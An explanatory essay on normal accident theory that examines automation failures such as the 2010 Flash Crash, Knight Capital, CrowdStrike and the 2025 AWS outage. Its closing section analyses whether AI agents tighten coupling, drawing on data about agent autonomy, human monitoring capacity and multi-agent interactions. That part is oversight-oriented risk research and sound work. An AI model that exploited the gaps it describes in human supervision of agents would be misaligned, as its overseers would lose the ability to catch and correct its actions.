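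Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, challenged the theory's main example by arguing that management failures, particularly failures to pass on information, explain the accident. There is good evidence for this argument. Before the accident, an engineer had urged his company to warn other plants about a similar failure at Davis-Besse, so somebody had foreseen the most important part of the accident.

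Perrow's supporters can reply that a warning looks decisive only afterwards, when everyone knows which of many memos mattered. This is a reasonable defence of the managers, but it weakens the definition of a normal accident. If a normal accident is one that nobody could foresee, a written warning about the central interaction should disqualify Three Mile Island. Defining it instead as an accident that the people in the control room did not understand in time would clearly include Three Mile Island, but also many accidents that better communication could have prevented. Excluding Three Mile Island would remove the theory's best-documented disaster, and Perrow had already excluded the best-known disasters of the 1980s.

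Some accidents result from the kind of hidden interaction Perrow was concerned about but fall outside his definition of an accident, which requires a combination of failures. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, a robotic spacecraft. Leveson and colleagues explain that when its legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced brief signals that the software registered as a landing, so it shut down the engines too early. The legs moved as expected and the software followed its specification. No part had failed, so a duplicate of either would not have helped.

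### Tests against accident rates

Frederick Wolf, a business scholar, tried to replace Perrow's judgements with measurements. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he noted that there had been very few tests of the theory since Perrow's book appeared. According to Sammarco's dissertation, Wolf studied 36 petroleum refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997.

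Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processes connected by pipes. At each junction, staff monitor and control quantities such as pressure, temperature and flow. He estimated complexity by multiplying together the number of states that each of these quantities could be in:

C = ∏ Qᵢⱼₖ

Here Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of quantity k at junction j in process i, and ∏ means these numbers are multiplied together. If each quantity can be low, normal or high, a plant with 10 such quantities has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations, and one with 20 has about 3.5 billion. The index is useful for ranking refineries, but it doesn't measure how many times harder one is to understand than another.

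Wolf classified coupling by the type of manufacturing process. He counted continuous processes as more tightly coupled because their steps follow a fixed sequence with little slack. Batch and semi-continuous processes are more flexible, so he counted them as less tightly coupled.

The refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions. This is better evidence than a collection of famous accidents because it compares plants in the same industry with similar hazards. But Sammarco points out that the index applies only to refineries and that a single label for a whole process is a coarse measure of coupling. The index also rises with the number of processes and junctions, so the results may partly reflect size, since a larger refinery has more equipment that can leak or catch fire. The results support a link between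 Perrow's two properties and accidents in general, but they don't show that the extra accidents were normal accidents, because a release may result from an ordinary broken part.

Wolf's larger follow-up study, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), bears more directly on slack. He compared 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases. He suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. Money may also affect accidents in other ways, such as through maintenance, so the relationship does not prove that a lack of slack caused the releases. It does fit the hospital and power-grid cases, in which coupling tightened without changes to the equipment.

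In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco (2005) asked 32 people to operate a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting system. He represented the software's requirements as a network and calculated 15 measures of its structure, such as the number of independent paths through it. Five of these measures correlated with how predictable, observable and usable people found the system. People rated the more complex version worse on all three qualities.

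Sammarco's experiment supports the claim that complexity makes a system harder to understand, which would lengthen the required time. It did not measure accidents, and it did not test coupling, because the three of Perrow's features that he chose all concern complexity. In 2005 he knew of only one earlier attempt, Wolf's, to turn Perrow's theory into measurements.

### Software that was accident-prone before anyone used it

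Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, that both schools overlook how the military buys and develops software before a system goes into operation. US defence contractors have often used a "waterfall" process, in which they complete the requirements, design and programming in sequence and test the product with its users near the end. By the time operators discover a problem, correcting the basic design may be too expensive.

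In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air defence system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Its software contained a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they hadn't prioritised the upgrade because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Ding argues that this was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause and had a remedy.

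Ding makes a similar argument about the USS Vincennes, whose crew reported that an Iranian airliner was descending when it was climbing. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the ship's main software contractor, had asked for a display showing how quickly an aircraft's altitude was changing. The system went into service without one, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves during a fight. The 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the contractor. Ding's account is compatible with Rudolph and Repenning's explanation that the crew were overloaded, because a missing display makes each aircraft take more mental work.

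In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's new touch-screen controls let crew members at different stations take over the steering, which caused confusion about who was in control. The developers had not consulted the navy's specialists in how people use equipment, and sailors later told the navy that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

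Ding compares these accidents with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when the US Air Force used planning software that its own team had developed with frequent feedback from users. The number of flights overloaded the software, but the team fixed it within 12 hours while talking to its users. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on one success over 17 days in a very different kind of task, and all four cases are American.

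Ding accepts that Perrow's theory fits part of the case in which a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet over Iraq in 2003. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their signals could combine to create a false missile track, and this problem would have been hard to discover during development. He also argues that procurement can leave a military with a complex, tightly coupled system. In that case, developing the software differently may prevent accidents that seem inevitable to the people who later operate the system.

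### Inevitable, or only more likely?

Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia proposed in 2009 that normal accident theory and high-reliability theory seem to conflict because they describe different points in time. On this reading, high-reliability research covers the long period in which people find and correct small faults, while Perrow's theory covers what happens once several faults have combined and are spreading faster than people can understand them. The same staff could therefore work reliably for years and still have an accident.

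This explains how both groups could have described what they saw accurately. It does not show how likely the bad morning is, and Shrivastava and his colleagues acknowledged that it does not make either theory easier to disprove. An accident seems to confirm Perrow's theory, but a lack of accidents may only mean that not enough time has passed. Similarly, if an organization with good practices has an accident, someone can say it had stopped being highly reliable. Perrow was unimpressed by the proposal and titled his reply *What's Needed Is Application, Not Reconciliation*.

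The claim that an accident is inevitable also depends on how long one waits. If the chance of an accident is p in each year of operation, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in n years is:

P(at least one accident) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Given unlimited time, an accident is practically certain in any system with a constant risk above zero, including a dam, so inevitability in this sense does not distinguish complex, tightly coupled systems from others. Over a limited period, the chance of an accident depends on the size of the risk. If 400 reactors each run for 30 years, they accumulate 12,000 reactor-years. The chance of at least one serious accident in that time is about 70 percent if the risk is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and about 1.2 percent if it is one in a million.

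Perrow needed the stronger claim that no reasonable effort can make the risk in such systems low enough. None of the studies establishes this. Air traffic control is evidence against it as a general rule, because people loosened the coupling and kept the system useful. Leveson's examples show that some safety measures also reduce complexity.

The claim that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents is much better supported than the claim that they make accidents unavoidable. Complexity increases the time people need to respond to a problem, while tight coupling reduces the time they have. Wolf's study of refineries also provides some statistical support. The size of the effect is uncertain because the evidence from accident rates comes from one industry and relies on rough measures. How much risk is acceptable depends on how bad the worst accident could be. A one in 10,000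 chance each year may be tolerable for a fire that damages a refinery but not for an accidental nuclear war.

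## What happens when automation acts faster than people can?

Computers now run many processes that people once ran by hand, and a fault in one can spread before anyone notices it. Some of the best records of such failures come from stock markets and large technology companies. They show when each failure began, when the first sign appeared, when people understood it, when it stopped spreading and when they had repaired the damage. The software in these cases was conventional and followed rules its programmers had written.

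### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog Can Turtles Fly reprinted the report's summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

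Prices had already fallen that day because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to supply 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and it had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes.

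High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began selling aggressively to reduce their holdings. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed the program's earlier sales.

A simple model shows how this can get out of control. Let V be the number of contracts traded in a minute, U the trading unconnected with the program's sales, and k the number of times other traders resell each of its contracts within the minute. The program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells adds 1 + k to the volume:

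V (this minute) = U + 0.09 × (1 + k) × V (previous minute)

If U is 10,000 and nobody resells, the program's selling settles at about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract, it settles at almost 2,000. If k, the number of resales per contract, is above about ten, 0.09 × (1 + k) exceeds 1 and the selling grows without limit. Real trading is less regular, but the regulators found contracts passing rapidly back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

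The market's buffer was its stock of waiting buy orders. By 2:45:28, orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1 percent of the morning's level. Over the previous 13 minutes, investors trading for longer-term reasons had, as a group, sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, an average of 38 a second. At that rate, the remaining orders would have lasted 27 seconds. The price had just dropped 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

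Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Five seconds was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem, but recovery didn't require a diagnosis. The pause was long enough for the buffer to begin refilling. Nobody stopped the selling program either. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in the six minutes or so afterwards, while prices were rising. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the crash by itself. Researchers have since disputed how much the program contributed to the crash.

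The pause in futures trading did not protect individual shares. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had built automatic pauses into their own systems to give staff time to assess the market. Staff now had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms withdrew completely. Others traded by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could cover only some of their usual shares.

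These pauses were sensible for each firm but harmed the market, because they removed buyers while others' sell orders kept arriving. The futures exchange's pause, by contrast, had stopped buying and selling together. Some sell orders were now filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms post far from the market price to meet a duty to quote, and shares sold for as little as a penny.

By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned to normal. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40 p.m. Less extreme trades stood, including sales at half the 2:40 price.

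### Knight Capital

Senior staff at Knight Capital, a large US broker, saw signs of trouble as soon as the market opened on 1 August 2012, yet the failure continued for about 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that began that morning. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

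In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag still switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working instruction to stop. It kept sending orders for shares that Knight's customers had already received.

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened at 9:30, when an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

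When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held unmatched trades. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the limits it was meant to track, and fell behind when volume was high. Like the crew at Three Mile Island, they could see that something was wrong but had poor instruments for finding the cause.

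Staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the flag began to switch on Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response to a fault, but it failed here because the fault came from a server that had never received the change.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute of the failure, which nearly bankrupted it, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

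Forty-five minutes is a generous time for a diagnosis by the standards of the nuclear handbooks. But they mostly deal with failures that do serious harm only once some limit is crossed, such as a minimum water level. Knight's losses began almost at once and kept growing, so any time spent diagnosing the fault with the router still connected was expensive.

Staff could have disconnected it without knowing the cause. Let q be the chance that a fault is serious, c the loss per minute if it is, and s the cost per minute of disconnecting. Ignoring other considerations, stopping is worthwhile when:

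q × c > s

Suppose, for illustration, that disconnecting the router would have cost Knight $100,000 a minute in lost business. If c, the loss from a serious fault, was $10 million a minute, staff should have disconnected it once they saw more than a 1 percent chance of such a fault. They had no way of knowing c that morning, which is a good reason to set such a rule beforehand. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

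An automatic limit would have been far quicker. The account where the trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted holdings built up at an even rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

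Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders too.

People can debate whether this was a normal accident, just as they did with Three Mile Island. Several small faults combined in a way that confused the people in charge, but the SEC thought a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the event.

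### CrowdStrike

In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike had a much simpler failure that took far longer to repair. Its Falcon software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The update contained a faulty file that a bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let through. Falcon loaded the file and tried to read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows.

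CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed more than eight million computers, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, or over 8.5 million, according to The Stack.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* explains that some machines kept crashing before they could download the corrected file. Someone then had to repair each of them directly, on the machine itself. If each repair took 15 minutes, a million machines would need 250,000 hours of work.

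CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows sensors online, meaning Falcon programs running on customers' computers, was back to more than 97 percent of its pre-update level by the evening of 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July. These percentages may make the repair look more complete than it was, because they include computers that never crashed. If only a small share of the computers crashed, many of those could still have been offline when the figure reached 97 percent.

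The relation between spread and repair is easy to write down. If a failure damages a machines a minute for t minutes, and people can repair b machines a minute, the repair takes:

R = a × t / b

Nearly six days passed between the release of the update and the 97 percent figure, about a hundred times as long as the update was available. The company's engineers reacted fairly quickly, but the file reached customers automatically and people had to do much of the repair.

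This was a common-mode failure. The computers failed together because they shared a supplier and a file, and none had to affect another. In Perrow's terms it was probably also a component failure accident, since engineers could readily trace how the bad file caused the crashes.

CrowdStrike released its main Falcon software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It applied neither safeguard to this type of update, because such updates were meant to respond quickly to new threats. It had also tested this kind of file in March and had released four without trouble. It released the fifth and sixth together on 19 July, and one was faulty.

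### Amazon's cloud outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, had an outage in October 2025 that involved programs interfering with each other. According to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the failure began in Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day.

Computers find DynamoDB, an AWS database, by looking up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. AWS updates these addresses automatically. One program writes a plan of which addresses to use, and another, the Enactor, applies it. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in different locations so that the service would keep working if one failed.

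That night, one copy of the Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, a second copy put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one. The second copy then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database in that region and left the system in a state that no copy could correct.

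This collision could not have happened with only one Enactor. The outage therefore illustrates Sagan's point that a backup can cause an accident by interacting with the system it backs up, although the extra Enactors may have prevented other failures that nobody recorded.

Connections failed immediately. Engineers found the source by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the start, though Amazon's statement that day gave the time as 12:26. Some of AWS's own repair tools depended on the database, so engineers had to get those working first. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes into the outage and less than halfway through it.

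AWS uses another program to manage the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. This program must regularly renew a "lease" on each server, and many leases expired while the database was down. When the database returned, the program tried to renew them all. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, which added more attempts to the queue, a condition AWS calls "congestive collapse."

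Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 servers need a lease, the program can complete 200 a second, and an attempt expires after 300 seconds. If the program works on all of them at the same time, they would all finish after 500 seconds, so every attempt expires first and no server gets a lease. Limiting the program to 50,000 at a time allows the system to recover, because each batch finishes in 250 seconds and all the servers have leases after 500.

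This closely resembles the tipping point in Rudolph and Repenning's model of overloaded people, where a backlog slows work and keeps growing after its cause has gone. In this case computers were doing the work, so the doubts about how stress affects people do not apply.

AWS had no established procedure for the situation, and its engineers proceeded carefully to avoid causing more trouble. After trying several remedies, they limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting parts of the system. All the leases were back by 5:28. The delay had created a backlog in another program that connects new virtual machines to the network, and the backlog did not clear until 10:36.

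Automatic health checks, a safety feature, added to the problem. They tested new machines before the machines' network connections were ready, wrongly marked healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Engineers switched off part of this mechanism at 9:36 a.m., and the equipment returned to service. Like the trading firms' pauses in 2010, the health checks protected users from an apparent local fault but reduced the capacity that everyone shared.

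All of this comes from the company that had the outage, which has some interest in making its engineers look good. The company does openly acknowledge a design defect and a missing procedure, though.

### How fast failures spread, become clear and can be undone

The times below are in US Eastern time for the Flash Crash and Knight Capital, UTC for CrowdStrike and Pacific time for AWS.

| | Flash Crash | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike | AWS |
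|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure begins** | 2:32 p.m. | 9:30 a.m. | 04:09 UTC | 11:48 p.m. |
| **First sign** | Steep fall from 2:41 p.m. | Emails from 8:01 a.m. | Computers crash as they load the file | Connections fail at once |
| **People understand it** | Months later, and still in dispute | Not before the failed repair | By 05:27 UTC | 12:38 a.m. |
| **Spread stops** | 2:45:28 p.m. for futures, later for shares | About 10:15 a.m. | 05:27 UTC | 2:25 a.m. for the first fault, but others followed |
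| **Damage undone** | Partly, that evening | Knight bore the loss | Mostly within ten days | 2:20 p.m. for most services |

Some fast failures are dangerous mainly because nobody can understand them in time, but others are not. That explanation fits Knight fairly well. It fits CrowdStrike less well, because instant understanding could have shortened the spread by at most 78 minutes and would not have repaired any machine that had already crashed. In the Flash Crash, the market began to recover before anyone understood the fall.

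How long it took to undo the harm depended on what the automation had changed. Exchanges could cancel trades because they control the records, but cancelling every losing trade would have been unfair to the people on the other side. Millions of crashed computers needed physical or technical work. At AWS, the original fault took under three hours to correct, but correcting it released a backlog that took much longer to clear.

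Repair was also harder when it relied on the systems that had failed. CrowdStrike normally sent corrections to computers over the internet, but the crashing computers could not stay connected. AWS customers could not open support cases for almost three hours because a system that looked up their accounts was returning invalid responses.

Four cases cannot show how often automation causes this kind of trouble, and these four are well known because they went badly. When an automatic limit stops a faulty program in its first second, there may be nothing to investigate.

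### Do trading halts help?

Stock markets have long experience with automatic halts. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 percent in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The halt applied on every US exchange at once, so orders could not move to one that was still open.

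Starting in 2013, US exchanges replaced this rule with limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Separate rules stop the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day.

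The pause of 6 May 2010 is the clearest evidence that a halt can help. Futures stopped falling at that moment, and the regulators saw buyers return. But this is only one event, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. An advisory committee to the SEC and CFTC concluded that the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, as FOW reported in *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

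Halts can also encourage the selling they are supposed to stop. Investors who expect a halt to prevent them from trading have a reason to sell beforehand, and if many do, they push the price towards the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a market-wide halt. As prices neared the trigger, they became much more volatile, trading increased sharply and a halt became more likely. Market data supported the model's predictions.

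In an abstract of their paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), Chen and colleagues say that the overall effect of a halt depends on why investors trade. A halt does more harm if they are trying to share risks, and more good if they are speculating irrationally. The US market stopped four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Chen asked whether it had been necessary to pause so often during a major shock to the economy.

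*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), a small study of shares with daily price limits, also found a magnet effect. By one measure, the pull towards a share's upper limit was six times as strong when the market index came within 3 percent of a market-wide halt. This result may not hold more widely, because it depends on a small group of shares that reached their upper limits during a market collapse.

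China had the most discouraging experience with market-wide trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment. Because the two limits were much closer together than the US ones are, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second.

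These studies all concern market-wide halts, and their results may not apply to a pause of a few seconds. A very short pause should create much less of a rush to sell, because a seller who has to wait five seconds risks losing far less than one who has to wait until the next day. In Perrow's terms, a halt loosens coupling once it begins, but expecting a long one can tighten coupling beforehand by making people feel that they cannot wait.

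The magnet effect depends on traders who know about the halt and act early. Disconnecting a faulty order router or withdrawing a software update gives no one a reason to act early. Those systems are more likely to run into trouble when they restart, because requests may have piled up while they were stopped, as they did at AWS.

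## Do AI agents make systems more tightly coupled?

An AI agent receives a goal and chooses the steps towards it, using tools that change things outside itself, such as a company's code or payment system. The software in these four cases instead followed procedures that programmers had written in advance. An agent's flexibility could keep a system running after a fault that would stop an ordinary program, but it could also connect parts of the system in ways that nobody planned.

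Researchers applied Perrow's theory to AI before agents were common, including Matthijs Maas in a 2018 conference paper on "normal AI accidents". In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed the AI systems of the time near universities on Perrow's chart, as complex but loosely coupled, because few applications fed one model's output into another. They expected later systems to join nuclear plants in the complex, tightly coupled cell as people connected models to one another and to machines such as cars.

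Their evidence for complexity included the size of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Size makes a model hard to understand, but Perrow's interactive complexity concerns unplanned effects between parts. A small model with access to many tools can also produce those effects. Their point about lost checkpoints is stronger. Early translation software worked in separate stages, and developers could check each result before the next stage began. A single neural network now does the whole job, which leaves developers no intermediate result to check.

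### Fast actions and irreversible actions

Speed tightens coupling when it lets a mistake reach an irreversible step before anyone can respond. A system can be fast without being tightly coupled. An agent may rewrite a hundred files in a minute, but if the computer keeps the old versions, people have weeks to restore them. A slower agent may spend an hour drafting a message to 10,000 customers, but nobody can take the message back once the agent sends it.

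Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula for the effect of automation on harm:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E(S | H)

P(F) is the chance that the system fails on a given decision. P(H | F, A) is the chance that the failure leads to harm, given a level of automation A between 0 and 1, and E(S | H) is the average severity of that harm. Most work on AI risk tries to reduce P(F) by making models more accurate. Under the formula, a model can become more dangerous with no change in its accuracy if its operator removes the checks on what it does.

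Suppose an agent gets 2 percent of payments wrong, and each wrong payment that goes through costs $1,000. If a person checks every payment and catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, the expected loss is $2 per payment (0.02 × 0.1 × $1,000), compared with $20 without the check.

Srivastava and Sah assume that a wrong action always causes harm once the system carries it out. This leaves out recovery, which matters most for coupling. To include it, one can multiply the expected loss by 1 − u, where u is the chance that people reverse a wrong action in time. If a bank could recall 95 percent of wrong payments, its expected loss without a human check would fall from $20 to $1, which is less than the loss with a human check and no recall. The formula also assumes that automation does not change how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah illustrate it with the Knight Capital case but do not test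 it on data. The formula is useful for comparing safeguards, but it can't predict losses.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on whether agents' actions can be reversed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined almost a million individual actions that customers' agents had taken through its public service. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude itself rated each action separately, and some of the actions may have been part of tests.

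Even a small share of irreversible actions can matter over a long series. If each action independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action in n actions would be 1 − 0.992ⁿ, or about 8 percent for 10 actions and 55 percent for 100. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most agents would have a lower chance than this and a few would have a much higher one.

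### The marks of coupling, one by one

Whether an AI agent makes a system more tightly coupled depends partly on what it replaces. The table applies Perrow's characteristics of tight coupling to an agent that replaces a person and to one that replaces a fixed program.

| Mark of tight coupling | Agent replaces a person | Agent replaces a fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Steps cannot wait | Tighter: pauses between steps shrink | Often looser: the agent is slower and can stop to ask |
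| Fixed order | Little change | Looser: the agent can reorder its steps |
| Only one method | Depends on the task | Looser: the agent can try another tool |
| Little slack | Tighter if the organization then cuts staff | Tighter if people have more varied output to check |
| Substitutes only by design | Tighter if nobody can still do the job by hand | Looser: the agent may find a substitute |

The best data on pauses come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic measured how long it worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

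Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A user's instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent took about eight actions per instruction when the user made most of the detailed decisions, and about 16 when the agent did most of the planning. The study excluded sessions that ran without a user present, which account for a substantial share of activity and presumably have the longest gaps between human turns.

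Fewer pauses give a person fewer chances to notice a mistake. But Perrow's test is whether the process can wait, and programming usually can. If a user stops Claude Code halfway through an edit, the unfinished file does no harm while it sits there. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, so much of what researchers know about agents comes from work that is easy to interrupt. The same agent would not be easy to interrupt if it were running a chemical process or trading shares.

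Agents can also restore pauses by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps only when the model shows some uncertainty, so an agent that misreads the situation and shows no doubt will carry on.

The task often determines the order of steps, and flexible workers then help little. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams, giving both the same prompts, tools and total amount of computing. In a planning game where players craft objects from materials in a strict sequence, every team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. The teams split the work into separate jobs, such as looking up a recipe and checking the inventory, although each step depended on the one before.

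Letting an agent choose its methods can loosen coupling, but it can also make the system more complex. If one tool stops working, the agent may reach the same result with another, which is what Perrow meant by equifinality. But the people in charge may not know that the agent can use the other tool, or what else depends on that tool. Xing and Lin (2025) add in *Looking Forward* that agents often produce different results when they repeat the same task, so a method that worked safely in a test may not be the one the agent uses next time.

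### How much can people check?

Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

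That is a reasonable reading, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people catch mistakes in time. People supplied missing technical information or corrections in only 32 percent of interruptions, and in 17 percent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions applied to experienced users, they would correct the agent or add information in about 3 percent of turns. Anthropic did not measure how long after a mistake people interrupted. Measuring that delay would show whether monitoring works as well as approval.

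On Anthropic's public service, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic regards these figures as upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Supervision therefore appears to be less common on the tasks where a person would have the most trouble working out what went wrong.

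People also have limited time to read what agents produce. Anthropic found that Claude Code wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take 10 minutes to read carefully at 240 words a minute. The median turn took only 45 seconds to run, although that figure comes from a different sample. Suppose one person supervises several agents, each of which produces 2,400 words every half hour. The person can read six of these outputs an hour. Two agents produce four, which leaves a third of the person's time free. Three agents produce six, so any interruption creates a backlog that never clears. People can skim the text or run automatic tests, but they then depend on a summary or a test to reveal faults.

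*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) expresses this limit with the law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances. The paper argues that a company which gets better at launching agents will find it harder to supervise them, because the number of ways the agents can interact grows faster than the staff's ability to respond. The argument is plausible, but variety is hard to count in practice, so a company would struggle to tell when it had reached the limit.

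### Links that nobody planned

Agents can affect one another through shared files, memory and tools without exchanging a message. If one agent corrects a customer's address while another uses the old one to send a parcel, both may work as intended and the parcel still goes to the wrong address. People in a small team, by contrast, usually know who else is working on a shared file or account.

The problem grows when the agents belong to different organizations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organization controls all the agents, several organizations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the last two, interactions between agents can cause a failure that no single organization can stop. For example, a company can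 switch off its own purchasing agent, but not the supplier's agent that is still acting on the order.

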